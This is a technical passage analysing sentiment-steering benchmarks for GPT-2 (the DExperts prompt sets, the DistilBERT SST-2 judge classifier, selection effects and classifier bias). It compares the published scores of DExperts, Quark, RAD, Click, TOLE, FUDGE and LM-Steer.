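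Papers that reuse the prompts differ in how clearly they explain where the labels come from. *DisCup* (2022), which presents a method that trains a steering prefix for GPT-2 Large, states that they come from that model's own output. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) attributes them to "GPT2-base", a name for the smallest GPT-2, and then steers GPT-2 Large. *LiFi* (2024), which presents a method based on graded control codes, uses the three sets with GPT-2 Medium. DisCup did worse there than in its original paper, and *LiFi* suggests the smaller base model as a possible reason. If so, GPT-2 Medium may be harder to steer, or the prompts may lead it to a different sentiment than they do GPT-2 Large.

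*Click* (2023) avoids the problem by keeping GPT-2 Large and reusing the baseline texts that Liu and colleagues had generated. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) compares the steering method NeuroSteer with earlier methods on the neutral and negative prompts, and warns that the base models differ in size. The models probably also differ in their starting points, since the 0% on the negative prompts is a property of GPT-2 Large.

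### Chance in the selection

Even for GPT-2 Large, 25 continuations give only a rough idea of how a prompt leans. Call p the prompt's true positive share, meaning the percentage of positive continuations in an unlimited number of samples. The number of positives among 25 independent samples follows a binomial distribution, so the probability that a prompt passes as neutral is

C(25,12) p¹²(1 − p)¹³ + C(25,13) p¹³(1 − p)¹² = 5,200,300 × [p(1 − p)]¹²

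where C(25,12) is the number of ways to choose 12 continuations out of 25. For the negative set the probability is (1 − p)²⁵, and for the positive set it is p²⁵ + 25p²⁴(1 − p). The table gives the results for several true shares. A dash stands for less than 0.5%.

| True positive share | Passes as neutral | Passes as negative | Passes as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | 78% | – |
| 5% | – | 28% | – |
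| 10% | – | 7% | – |
| 30% | 4% | – | – |
| 40% | 19% | – | – |
| 50% | 31% | – | – |
| 60% | 19% | – | – |
| 70% | 4% | – | – |
| 90% | – | – | 27% |
| 95% | – | – | 64% |
| 99% | – | – | 97% |

More than two thirds of perfectly balanced prompts fail the neutral test, and many unbalanced ones pass. The proportion of balanced and unbalanced prompts in the neutral set depends on how common each true share was among the 100,000 prompts. If every share from 0 to 100% were equally common, about three in ten neutral prompts would have a true share below 40% or above 60%. But the errors in the two directions would largely cancel out, so the set's average would stay close to 50%.

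The errors can't cancel out at the extremes, because no share is below zero. A prompt with no positives in 25 samples may have a true share of 0.1% or 5%, and any true share above zero raises the average. If all shares were equally common, the negative set would have a true average of 3.7%, though the real figure could be lower if strongly negative prompts were especially common. The positive set should be somewhat less extreme than the negative one, since a prompt with a true share of 90% qualifies for the positive set 27% of the time, while a prompt with a true share of 10% qualifies for the negative set only 7% of the time.

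Liu and colleagues report that unsteered GPT-2 Large produces 50.02% positive continuations on the neutral prompts, 0.00% on the negative prompts and 99.08% on the positive prompts. These figures almost certainly come from the same continuations used to select the prompts. They don't say so, but the 0.00% is hard to explain otherwise. The negative set has 62,500 continuations, so a figure that rounds to 0.00% allows at most three positive ones. A fresh batch would have so few only if the true average were around 0.005% or less, and the selection rule lets in many prompts with far higher true rates.

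The other two figures also fit. Nearly equal numbers of neutral prompts with 12 and 13 positives would give 50.02%, and about 1,925 positive prompts with 25 positives and 575 with 24 would give 99.08%. The texts that Liu and colleagues released can be used to test this directly. If the explanation is right, every neutral prompt must have exactly 12 or 13 positive continuations in the original samples, whereas no more than about 31% would in fresh samples.

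This doesn't affect comparisons between steering methods, since each method generated new text for prompts that were already fixed. It affects only the gap between a method and the unsteered model. With fresh samples, GPT-2 Large would probably score a few percent on the negative prompts instead of zero. DExperts scored 36%, so its lead would shrink only a little. But the DExperts variant without an expert scored 4.43%, which may be no improvement over the unsteered model.

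*Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (2024) provides a separate measurement for the neutral prompts. It tests a method that replaces one influential word in each prompt with "positive" or "negative", and for comparison it also runs GPT-2 on the unchanged prompts, which gave 52% positive texts. The selection effect would, if anything, put the figure slightly below 50%, because negative-leaning prompts were more common to begin with. Different sampling settings may explain the small rise. The neutral set still seems to be roughly balanced for GPT-2 when other researchers use it.

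### Short openings: the PPLM prefixes

Two other kinds of prompts are common in sentiment tests. The table compares them with the DExperts sets by the percentage of unsteered texts that each paper's classifier classified as having the target sentiment.

| Prompt set | Number | Form | Origin of the label | Unsteered texts on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts, neutral | 5,000 | Half a web sentence | GPT-2 Large's output | 50% |
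| DExperts, negative | 2,500 | Half a web sentence | GPT-2 Large's output | 0% |
| DExperts, positive | 2,500 | Half a web sentence | GPT-2 Large's output | 1% |
| PPLM, sentiment | 15 | A few words | No label | 52% |
| PREADD, negative reviews | 1,000 | First 32 tokens | Whole review | 14% |
| PREADD, positive reviews | 1,000 | First 32 tokens | Whole review | 17% |

Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on 15 openings such as "The chicken", "The potato" and "The country", which barely constrain what the model writes next. In one negative example, PPLM continued "The chicken" as "The chickenpox epidemic" and went on to write about the flu. Steering is easier here than after an opposing prompt, because the opening has no opposing sentiment to overcome. A high score on these openings is therefore weak evidence that a method can change the tone of a text that already has one.

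The set is also very small. Dathathri and colleagues generated 45 texts for each sentiment, or 90 per method, so each text changes a method's accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. An accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, even if all 90 texts were independent. They are not quite independent, because each combination of opening and sentiment has three texts, and a method that happens to write good restaurant reviews has an advantage on the openings that mention chicken or potatoes. The DExperts neutral set has 125,000 continuations from 5,000 openings, so chance affects its results far less.

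Huang and Tang (2025) still used the 15 prefixes in *CtrlDiff*, to test a language model that writes text in blocks instead of token by token. They describe 15 texts per sentiment, or 30 in total, so each text would count for 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. Their accuracy of 84.1% doesn't match any whole number of texts out of 30, so they may have averaged several runs. Their classifier scores for CTRL and PPLM are identical to those that Dathathri and colleagues published in 2019, which suggests that they compared their new texts with the old results.

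A larger version adds the 20 prefixes that Dathathri and colleagues had used for steering topics, such as "The issue focused", for a total of 35. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) ran existing systems on these 35 prompts, the 5,000 neutral DExperts prompts, 1,571 items from a story-completion test and 625 captions. Scores were generally higher on the 35 prefixes. PPLM's output, for instance, had the right sentiment 82% of the time on these prefixes and 74% over all four sets. The overall averages weight each set by its size, so the 35 prefixes count for 0.5% of the total and the neutral prompts for 69%. Lorandi and Belz didn't include the opposing prompts, so their comparison can't show which methods work on them.

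### Movie reviews as prompts

Pei and colleagues built prompts opposed to the target sentiment from IMDb movie reviews, without using a language model. They cut 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews to their first 32 tokens, and the task was to continue each for 64 tokens with the opposite sentiment. Without steering, their base model, OPT-6.7B, did this in 16.8% of cases after positive reviews and 14.1% after negative ones.

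Those starting points are well above the 0% and 1% of the DExperts sets, probably for two reasons. Nobody had removed the prompts after which the model sometimes changed its tone, and the label applies to the whole review, while the first 32 tokens may only name the film's director. A prompt that does state an opinion can do so at greater length than a prompt of 4 to 10 tokens, which gives the model more text to stay consistent with. The longer continuation helps the method, however, because 64 tokens leave room for a "but" and a change of sentiment.

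When labels don't depend on a model, a researcher can give the same reviews to any base model and measure its starting point without a selection effect. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023) repeats the design on Llama 2 13B, Pythia 12B and MPT-7B, again with 1,000 reviews of each kind, cut after 32 tokens. *Palette of Language Models* (2025) applies a similar test to Llama 2 7B and MPT-7B, among others, and describes the setting as hostile because language models tend to continue in line with the preceding text.

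The drawback is that these prompts cover a narrow subject. Guiding models trained on movie reviews have already seen similar text, so the test can't show whether they would also change the tone of a news story. The instructions can narrow the task further. The instruction in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* specifies "a positive movie review", whereas Pei and colleagues told the model to expect a text with a very positive sentiment.

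Cutting the reviews off earlier makes the test easier. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) kept only the first 2 to 8 words of 600 IMDb reviews and steered an existing GPT-2 fine-tuned on IMDb toward positive text. Few reviewers give their verdict that early, so most of these openings should be easy to continue positively.

*Controlled Text Generation for Large Language Model with Dynamic Attribute Graphs* (2024) takes its opposing prompts from SST-5 instead and uses them with five base models, from the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 to Llama 2 13B. These prompts would be a problem for DExperts because its expert and anti-expert were apparently trained on all the non-neutral sentences in SST-5, so their training data would contain the test sentences, including their endings.

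## What the share of positive outputs measures

Once a method has continued every prompt 25 times, the judge classifier labels each continuation positive or negative. The positive share is the percentage of positive labels, averaged over the prompts. If the test has N prompts and kᵢ is the number of positive labels for prompt i, then

positive share = (100 / N) × Σᵢ (kᵢ / 25)

Every prompt has the same number of continuations, so the average share per prompt equals the share of all continuations labeled positive. This average doesn't show how the positive continuations are distributed across prompts. A share of 36% on the negative prompts, about what DExperts reached, could mean 9 positive continuations after every prompt, or 25 after 36% of the prompts and none after the rest. In the first case, a user who generates several continuations of a prompt will nearly always find a positive one.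 In the second, most prompts produce none.

Control accuracy combines the two steering directions. Let S⁺ be the positive share when the target is positive and S⁻ the positive share when the target is negative. Then

control accuracy = [S⁺ + (100 − S⁻)] / 2 = 50 + (S⁺ − S⁻) / 2

Liu and colleagues report that, on the neutral prompts, DExperts with the large pair produced positive outputs 94.46% of the time when the target was positive and 3.77% of the time when it was negative. It therefore hit the negative target 96.23% of the time, and its control accuracy, averaged over the two targets, is about 95.3%.

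A model that ignores the target scores 50%, whatever its usual tone. If it writes 80% positive text for both targets, it is right 80% of the time for the positive target and 20% for the negative one, which averages to 50%. In the second form of the formula, S⁺ and S⁻ are equal and cancel out. A control accuracy near 50% can therefore mean that steering had no effect. It can also come from a method that is more accurate in one direction than the other, and so can higher scores. A score of 75% could mean 75% in each direction, or 100% in one and 50% in the other.

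The 50% baseline holds only if both targets use the same prompts. With opposing prompts, the model is steered toward positive sentiment on negative prompts and toward negative sentiment on positive prompts. The published shares of positive outputs for unsteered GPT-2 Large are 0.00% on the negative prompts and 99.08% on the positive prompts, which give a control accuracy of about 0.5%. The corresponding shares for DExperts are 36.42% and 35.99%, which give 50.2%. On the neutral prompts, that accuracy would be no better than chance.

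### Which classifier is the judge?

Liu and colleagues say the judge was trained on SST-5 and describe it as the sentiment analysis classifier from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and maintains a widely used software library for running them. Later papers name SST-2 instead. Deng and Raffel give it as the training data for their classifier, a DistilBERT model from Hugging Face, and Lu and colleagues link to the exact version, distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english. Troshin and colleagues also used a DistilBERT classifier from Hugging Face. DistilBERT is a smaller, faster version of BERT, a Google language model that researchers often turn into classifiers.

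These descriptions almost certainly refer to one model. Hugging Face's library loads this version by default for sentiment analysis, according to *Behind the pipeline*, a lesson in the company's online course. It has two labels, as in the DExperts tests, whereas a classifier trained on all of SST-5 would normally have five. Ximing Lu and Yejin Choi worked on both DExperts and Quark, and the Quark paper lists the earlier DExperts scores next to its own. SST-2 and SST-5 come from the same treebank, so the classifier was trained on film reviews whichever dataset was used.

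Hugging Face's documentation for the model, *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, reports 91.3% accuracy on SST-2's validation sentences, compared with 92.7% for a BERT classifier. Even on these short sentences from film reviews, DistilBERT's label differs from the human one about once in 11 or 12 cases.

The documentation also warns of bias. The sentence "This film was filmed in COUNTRY" only states a fact, but changing the country from France to Afghanistan lowers the probability of a positive label from 0.89 to 0.08, which reverses the label.

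In comments on the Language Log post *Annals of AI bias* (2023), the linguist Mark Liberman and several readers reported trying other sentences in the model's web demo. Suggestions to eat Polish, Tunisian or Cantonese food, or barbecue, got negative labels with probabilities above 0.96, while a suggestion to eat Indian food got a positive one. A sentence about wanting to buy a car got a negative label, but one about having bought a car got a positive label. These labels are weak evidence of the writer's feelings. The prompts in the DExperts tests come from web pages, which often mention countries, food and products.

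### What two labels leave out

SST-2 omits the treebank's neutral sentences, so the judge was trained without neutral examples. It must still label neutral text positive or negative, and the published continuations contain plenty of it. Deng and Raffel print several continuations of "Meanwhile the iron and lead". The one from CTRL, steered toward negative text, compares the metal content with that of US bottled water in parts per million. The one from PPLM, steered toward positive text, is about the detection limit of a mass spectrometer. Neither expresses an opinion, but each counts as a full success or failure.

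Other continuations are easy to label. After the same prompt, RAD credited industries with supporting the British working class. DAPT, also steered toward positive text, described metal leaching from old pipes and furniture falling apart. Any reasonable classifier should label the first positive and the second negative. It should also label DExperts' negative continuation as negative, since that text is a complaint about "too many carts loaded with rusty iron bars". But stray numbers interrupt the complaint, and the sentiment label doesn't reflect that the text makes little sense.

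The label also doesn't show how strong the sentiment is. Liu and colleagues give two negative continuations of their prompt about trust in automation. At α = −2, DExperts wrote that automation "cannot truly be trusted" at a certain level of dependence. At α = −3.2, it wrote that automation "will fail because its logic is incoherent and artificial". The second is much harsher, but each counts as one negative text.

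The classifier computes a probability for each label, but the positive share uses only the more probable label, so positive probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. Averaging the probabilities wouldn't measure intensity either, because they measure the classifier's confidence. For example, "I've been waiting for a HuggingFace course my whole life" gets a positive probability of 0.960 in Hugging Face's lesson, and "Let's go eat babies" got 0.972 on Language Log.

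Words can also change their meaning outside film reviews. "Unpredictable" is praise when it describes a plot but a complaint when it describes brakes. The classifier may lean negative on web text in general. Liu and colleagues used it to collect the most positive 2% and the most negative 2% of OpenWebText for DAPT, so the two sets should have been about equal in size, but their appendix lists 264,837 positive documents and 1,208,186 negative ones. They may have taken 2% of the texts within each label, which would mean that the classifier had labeled about 82% of the web text negative. This would fit their finding that more prompts leaned negative than positive, though it's also possible that most web text really is negative.

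The score can also depend on whether the classifier receives the prompt along with the continuation. Liu and colleagues write that they scored the continuations, which leaves this open. If the classifier did receive the prompt, a scathing opening could keep the label negative even when the next 20 tokens were cheerful. Part of the score on the opposing prompts would then depend on words that no steering method could change.

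### How classification errors change the score

Suppose for now that every text really is either positive or negative. The effect of the judge's errors then depends on two rates. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the proportion of truly positive texts that the judge labels positive. Specificity is the proportion of truly negative texts that it labels negative. The observed positive share is

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

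The first term counts correct positive labels, and the second counts negative texts that the judge mislabels as positive.

Lorandi and Belz tested the judge on Yelp reviews and found a sensitivity (recall) of 88.49% and a precision of 92.18%, where precision is the proportion of positive labels that are correct. If half the reviews are positive, precision equals sensitivity / (sensitivity + 1 − specificity), which gives a specificity of about 92.5%. The average of sensitivity and specificity is then 90.5%, which matches the accuracy they report and confirms the even split.

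With these rates, the observed share could only range from 7.5%, for a method that wrote only negative text, to 88.5%, for one that wrote only positive text. On the neutral prompts, DExperts scored 94.46% when steered toward positive text and 3.77% when steered toward negative. Solving the formula for the true share gives impossible values of about 107% and −5%. Chance can't explain the discrepancy, because each target had 125,000 continuations. The judge's error rates must therefore be different on steered text than on Yelp reviews.

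One possible explanation is that the classifier makes fewer mistakes on steered continuations than on restaurant reviews. Many reviews mix praise and complaints over several sentences, while a steered continuation has at most 20 tokens and often contains strongly emotional words. But steering may also favor wording that this classifier labels positive whether or not the text is positive. That would raise its sensitivity and lower its specificity, and either effect could produce a high score.

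The next table shows how much this matters for DExperts. It gives the true share of positive outputs that would produce each published score, assuming a sensitivity of 99%.

| Specificity on steered text | Neutral prompts, observed 94.46% | Negative prompts, observed 36.42% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 33% |
| 80% | 94% | 21% |
| 70% | 93% | 9% |

The result for the neutral prompts hardly changes, because few of those texts are negative and the judge can mislabel only those as positive. After negative prompts, most texts remain negative, so false positives can make up much of the score. The scores on the opposing prompts are the better test of steering, but they are much more sensitive to the judge's errors.

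Errors that are the same for every method matter less when comparing methods. They multiply each true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, about 0.81 at the Yelp rates, and leave the order of the methods unchanged. A model that ignores the target still has a control accuracy of 50%, because the errors affect both directions equally.

If the judge's error rates differ between methods, the observed shares can differ even when the true shares are equal. Suppose two methods both produce 30% positive text after negative prompts, and the judge correctly labels 95% of the positive texts from each. If it mislabels 5% of the first method's negative texts and 20% of the second's, the observed shares are 32.0% and 42.5%. That gap is about as large as the one between DExperts and Quark, which scored 46.55% on these prompts. Error rates do seem to vary between methods, since the three classifiers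 that Lorandi and Belz used gave GeDi scores ranging from 81% to 98%.

The observed share of positive outputs also depends on how the classifier labels neutral texts. Suppose 40% of a method's texts are positive, 20% are negative and 40% are neutral, and the classifier is right about 95% of the positive and negative ones. If it labels 30% of the neutral texts positive, the observed share is 51%. If it labels 90% of them positive, the share is 75%. A method could therefore gain 24 percentage points without adding any opinion, by making factual text sound slightly more like text the classifier labels positive.

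### Where the judge and the methods overlap

Such gains are more likely when a method and the judge were trained on the same data. The table lists the overlaps and the results each could inflate.

| Overlap with the judge | Methods affected | What it could inflate |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's labels determined the test prompts | All | The gap to the unsteered model |
| The judge's labels determined the training texts | DAPT | DAPT's score |
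| Training on the same treebank | DExperts, PPLM, DisCup, LM-Steer, RAD | The score for wording typical of the treebank |
| Training on the judge's scores | Quark, PPO | The score for any text that the judge mislabels in the method's favor |

The judge's biases may have influenced which prompts entered each set, in addition to the chance effects of choosing prompts by 25 samples. For example, a matter-of-fact opening about Afghanistan could lead to 25 factual continuations that the judge labels negative, so the opening would count as a negative prompt. A method could then succeed on that prompt by changing the subject instead of the sentiment. The test isn't designed to favor any method, but this possibility makes its results harder to interpret.

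Training on text that the judge labels positive evidently doesn't guarantee a high score. For the positive target, DAPT was trained on documents that the judge had selected as positive based on their first 510 tokens, but its positive share was only 77.24% on the neutral prompts and 14.17% on the negative ones.

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) sentences used to train DExperts' expert and anti-expert apparently include the judge's training sentences. If positive reviews in the treebank happened to mention France often, the expert could learn to make "France" more probable and the judge could learn to treat it as a positive sign. The score would then rise without any change in sentiment. *DisCup* also trained its guiding classifier on SST-5. Deng and Raffel trained RAD's reward model on Amazon reviews and then, at a lower learning rate, on SST-2.

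Sharing the treebank with the judge seems to give only a small advantage. When Liu and colleagues retrained GeDi on SST-5 instead of IMDb reviews, its scores fell by about 1 to 2%, though a large advantage should have raised them. However, SST-5 is much smaller than the IMDb collection, so the loss of data may have hidden a gain. PPLM's classifier was also trained on SST-5, but PPLM scored only 52.68% when steering neutral prompts toward positive sentiment.

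Quark and PPO overlap most directly with the evaluation because both used the judge's score as the reward during training. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that Lu and colleagues ran for comparison. Training encouraged any change that raised the score, including changes that exploited the classifier's mistakes. A penalty for departing from the original GPT-2 limits such exploitation but can't rule it out.

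The published samples may show the problem. Lu and colleagues print three continuations per method for the positive target, and two of PPO's discuss films although the prompts don't mention them. One prompt compares Americans with Western Europeans, and its continuation includes "My first gripe with this film". The other begins "I know I'm not even", and its continuation comments on an actor's performance. None of Quark's three continuations discusses films, but three samples are too few to show how often this happens.

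Liu and colleagues found a similar drift in the positive expert, which tended to steer every text toward movies when used by itself. It scored 43.80% on the negative prompts, more than DExperts. Text that resembles a film review may therefore score higher, perhaps because the judge detects praise most easily in that form. The expert's training on positive text could also explain its higher score.

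RAD is a partial counterexample. Its reward model was not trained on the judge's scores, but its training data did include the judge's training sentences. At its strongest setting, RAD reached 63.57% positive outputs on the negative prompts, well above Quark.

The main reply to these concerns is that human raters favored the same methods. Liu and colleagues' raters preferred DExperts to every baseline for turning negative prompts positive, and Lu and colleagues' raters found Quark's text more positive than DExperts' in 32% of comparisons and less positive in 18%. These ratings make it unlikely that the overlaps explain the whole ranking. But they can't confirm a figure such as 94.46%, because the raters compared pairs of texts rather than judging whether each text was positive.

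## Classifier scores of DExperts and its successors

In the 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, DExperts raised the share of positive continuations that GPT-2 Large wrote for neutral prompts from 50% to 94.46% when the target was positive, and lowered it to 3.77% when the target was negative. Steering against the sentiment of the prompt was much harder. Only 36.42% of the continuations of negative prompts were positive with a positive target, and 35.99% of the continuations of positive prompts were still positive with a negative target.

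The table covers every method in the paper. It gives the percentage of texts with the target sentiment, so higher is better in every column. For the negative target, this is 100 minus the percentage of positive texts.

| Method | Neutral prompts, target positive | Negative prompts, target positive | Neutral prompts, target negative | Positive prompts, target negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 50.02 | 0.00 | 49.98 | 0.92 |
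| PPLM | 52.68 | 8.72 | 60.95 | 10.26 |
| CTRL | 61.81 | 18.88 | 62.37 | 20.95 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.72 | 4.43 | 65.95 | 6.25 |
| DAPT | 77.24 | 14.17 | 66.72 | 12.57 |
| Expert for the target, alone | 79.83 | 43.80 | 75.68 | 38.33 |
| GeDi | 86.01 | 26.80 | 91.27 | 60.43 |
| DExperts, small pair | 94.57 | 31.64 | 96.15 | 54.75 |
| DExperts, medium pair | 94.31 | 33.20 | 96.21 | 59.79 |
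| DExperts, large pair | 94.46 | 36.42 | 96.23 | 64.01 |

GeDi comes closest to DExperts on the positive prompts, where it scored slightly higher than the medium pair, whose models are the same size as GeDi's guiding model. It was 5 to 8 points behind that pair in the other three columns. PPLM's scores are less precise than the rest because they come from 500 neutral, 250 positive and 250 negative prompts, but its deficit is far too large to be due to chance.

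### Why the simpler methods fell short

With only an anti-expert, DExperts had a modest effect on neutral prompts and almost none on opposing ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that steering away from negative sentiment gives too little guidance toward positive sentiment. The formula suggests why this guidance is weakest after a negative prompt. In this variant the base model takes the expert's place, and after a negative prompt it also favors negative text. The formula then contrasts two models that both favor negative text, and the difference between them contains little that is positive. The variant also ran at a lower steering strength, 2.0 instead of 3.2, which may account for part of the gap.

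The positive expert shows the opposite pattern. When it was used alone, 43.80% of its continuations of negative prompts were positive, more than for any version of DExperts, but this was partly because it turned the text into talk about films. It was also less restricted, since DExperts can choose only among words that are already likely under the base model. That difference can't fully explain the result, because the negative expert was also unrestricted. Only 38.33% of its continuations of positive prompts were negative, far below the 64.01% for DExperts.

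CTRL learned its sentiment codes from Amazon reviews, and its scores suggest that the codes have little effect on other kinds of text. Liu and colleagues observe that on web text CTRL behaves much like an ordinary language model, with fluent output and weak control. In one positive continuation that Deng and Raffel print, CTRL follows "Meanwhile the iron and lead" with review-like text about parts that arrived in good condition and something the buyer had overlooked when ordering. CTRL is also a different base model, so these prompts may not be neutral for it. But a general lean toward one sentiment would raise one of its two scores on neutral prompts and lower the other, and both are about 62%.

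DAPT avoids unfamiliar text because its training documents and the test prompts come from the same web corpus. This helped on the neutral prompts but hardly at all on the opposing ones. Further training on positive documents makes a model's output more positive on average, but the model has also learned to continue a text in its opening tone.

### Later methods on the same prompts

Among the later methods, Quark and PPO retrain the base model with the judge's score as the reward, while RAD, its low-rank version and LM-Steer steer the model's output during decoding.

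*Click* retrains GPT-2 Large on pairs of its own texts. The model writes 20 continuations of the first two tokens of each training sentence, and the judge classifier labels them. The program then pairs texts that miss the target with texts that hit it, preferring a partner that the model considers only slightly less probable. For each pair, with y⁺ on target and y⁻ off target, the loss is

max(0, 15 + log P(y⁻) − log P(y⁺))

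The loss reaches zero only when the on-target text is e¹⁵ (about 3.3 million) times as probable as the other text. The model also trains on the SST-5 sentences that have the target sentiment.

TOLE, the method in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, leaves GPT-2 Large unchanged and trains a prompt made of numbers instead of words. It rewards each token for how much it changes a classifier's estimate. If the word "great" raises the estimated probability of positive sentiment from 0.5 to 0.9, that word gets a high reward and the words before it get nothing extra. Quark and PPO instead reward the text as a whole. TOLE's classifier is a small GPT-2 trained on SST-5, not the judge. TOLE also adds noise to the rewards to make the model less likely to learn the classifier's quirks.

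The next table again gives the percentage of texts on target. For RAD, k is the number of candidate tokens and β the steering strength. A dash means the paper reports no test.

| Method | Neutral prompts, target positive | Negative prompts, target positive | Neutral prompts, target negative | Positive prompts, target negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts, large pair | 94.46 | 36.42 | 96.23 | 64.01 |
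| PPO | 94.10 | 43.13 | 96.35 | 67.78 |
| Quark | 95.00 | 46.55 | 97.25 | 72.50 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 10 | 86.21 | 19.99 | 82.62 | 26.66 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 30 | 94.80 | 43.94 | 91.97 | 49.96 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 60 | 96.62 | 53.21 | 94.53 | 55.24 |
| RAD, k = 50, β = 10 | 86.66 | 22.43 | 84.87 | 32.78 |
| RAD, k = 50, β = 30 | 95.37 | 52.25 | 93.48 | 63.80 |
| RAD, k = 50, β = 60 | 97.00 | 63.57 | 95.55 | 71.25 |
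| Low-rank RAD, trained on labels, k = 40, β = 60 | 96.58 | 53.76 | – | – |
| Low-rank RAD, distilled, k = 40, β = 60 | 98.21 | 61.39 | – | – |
| LM-Steer on GPT-2 Small | 90.46 | 57.26 | 89.88 | 42.74 |
| LM-Steer on GPT-2 Medium | 95.36 | 56.98 | 92.90 | 47.68 |
| LM-Steer on GPT-2 Large | 90.70 | 41.23 | 91.98 | 45.16 |
| Fixed word bonuses | 86.40 | 25.64 | 85.72 | 26.28 |
| FUDGE | 96.92 | 56.04 | 98.76 | 66.84 |
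| DisCup | 91.58 | 49.92 | 90.64 | 60.80 |
| TOLE | 97.16 | 69.36 | 98.02 | 72.81 |
| Click | 96.70 | 85.78 | 95.42 | 90.62 |

On neutral prompts, distilled low-rank RAD scores best for the positive target and FUDGE for the negative target. Click scores best on opposing prompts for both targets. At its strongest setting, RAD beats DExperts in every case except neutral prompts with a negative target, where it left 4.45% of texts positive, compared with 3.77% for DExperts. RAD scores better than Quark when steering toward positive sentiment, but worse when steering toward negative.

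FUDGE, which Liu and colleagues did not test, scores higher than DExperts in all four columns. But its text was by far the least fluent in the TOLE comparison, so the higher scores don't make it the better method.

Training on the judge's labels doesn't by itself explain Click's large lead on the opposing prompts, because Quark also trained on them and reached only about half of Click's score on the negative prompts. To limit how far the model changes, Quark penalizes departures from the original GPT-2, whereas Click keeps training on film-review sentences with the target sentiment. Click therefore resembles the expert used alone, which already reached 43.80%, with additional training on the judge's labels. It may share the expert's drift toward films, which the sentiment score wouldn't show. Among the methods that did not train on the judge's labels, TOLE has the highest score on both opposing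 sets.

### Neutral prompts barely separate the methods

Averaging the two targets makes the difference between the prompt sets plain. RAD appears here at its strongest setting.

| Method | Control accuracy, neutral prompts | Control accuracy, opposing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.2 | 55.5 |
| DExperts, large pair | 95.3 | 50.2 |
| Click | 96.1 | 88.2 |
| Quark | 96.1 | 59.5 |
| RAD | 96.3 | 67.4 |
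| TOLE | 97.6 | 71.1 |
| FUDGE | 97.8 | 61.4 |

The seven methods score within 2.6 points of each other on neutral prompts, but their scores span 38 points on opposing prompts. Click ranks in the lower half on neutral prompts but leads by a wide margin on opposing ones.

The same thing happens when a single method is made stronger or weaker. Replacing the small DExperts pair with the large one changed the neutral scores by about a tenth of a point but added 5 points on the negative prompts and 9 on the positive ones. For RAD with 50 candidates, raising β from 30 to 60 added 1.6 points on neutral prompts with a positive target and 11.3 on negative prompts. Click also tests a worse way of pairing texts, which always picks the least probable partner. This lowered the score by 0.7 points on neutral prompts with a positive target and by 5.1 on negative prompts.

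A method can score high on neutral prompts without taking account of context. Han and colleagues tested a simple alternative to LM-Steer that learns one bonus or penalty for each token and applies it regardless of the preceding text. With a positive target, it scored 86.40% on neutral prompts, slightly more than GeDi. On prompts whose sentiment was opposite to the target, it scored about 26% in either direction, while GeDi scored 60.43% on the positive prompts. Making positive words more likely overall is apparently enough when the prompt is neutral.

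At β = 60, increasing RAD's number of candidates from 20 to 50 added 10 points on negative prompts with a positive target and 16 on positive prompts with a negative target, but only 0.4 on neutral prompts with a positive target. Opposing prompts may be hard because the base model's 20 most probable words include few that fit the target, such as cheerful words after a grim opening. With 50 candidates, RAD has more of them to choose from.

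Small differences near the ceiling are hard to interpret because the classifier mislabels about one in eleven or twelve short film-review sentences. Going from 94.46% to 98.21% on target removes about two thirds of the measured failures, which would matter to a company that generates millions of texts. But when the classifier marks only 2 to 5% of a method's texts as off target, many of those could be classifier errors, and a higher score might mean only that the text suits the classifier better. False positives can also inflate scores on the opposing prompts, but classifier errors are less likely to explain differences of 20 or 30 points.

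Random sampling matters much less. Even if every prompt produced 25 texts with the same label, the 95% margin of error for DExperts would be about 0.6 points on the neutral prompts and 1.9 on the negative ones. Troshin and colleagues reran RAD with 20 candidates and the positive target at all six steering strengths. Their twelve scores were all within 0.23 points of the published ones. This shows that the generation and scoring are repeatable, but not how much the results would change if someone retrained the reward model from scratch.

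### Steering toward negative is not always easier

DExperts was much better at steering positive prompts to negative continuations (64.01% classified as negative) than negative prompts to positive ones (36.42% classified as positive). Liu and colleagues suggest that it is easier to turn a positive text negative than the reverse, which is plausible for ordinary writing, where a single complaint can spoil a compliment. GeDi, PPO and Quark show gaps of 25 to 34 points in the same direction.

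The later results make it doubtful that this is a general property of language. The gap is about 8 points for RAD at its strongest setting, 5 for Click and 3 for TOLE. It reverses for LM-Steer on the small and medium models and for the two experts when each generates text alone. The positive prompts were selected slightly less strictly than the negative ones, and the classifier may favor the negative label on web text. Both would make the negative target easier, but they apply to every method, so they can't explain why the gap varies so much. The methods or their training data must contribute to this variation, but none of these papers isolates the cause.

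### Two problems with the LM-Steer rows

LM-Steer scored higher on the negative prompts with GPT-2 Small (57.26%) than with GPT-2 Large (41.23%), but this doesn't show that it works better on small models. The prompts were classed as negative based on GPT-2 Large's continuations. GPT-2 Small may well continue some of them positively without any steering, and Han and colleagues give no unsteered scores for the smaller models. They also list the DExperts versions under base models of 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, but those are the sizes of the experts, and the base model was always GPT-2 Large. Only the LM-Steer row for GPT-2 Large is therefore directly comparable with DExperts. It is better than DExperts on the negative prompts and worse in the other three columns.

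The other oddity is that 57.26 appears twice in the paper's results for GPT-2 Small. It is the share of positive continuations both for negative prompts when the target is positive sentiment and for positive prompts when the target is negative sentiment. This may be a coincidence or a copying mistake. If the figure for negative prompts is wrong, GPT-2 Small's lead over GPT-2 Large on those prompts may not be real.

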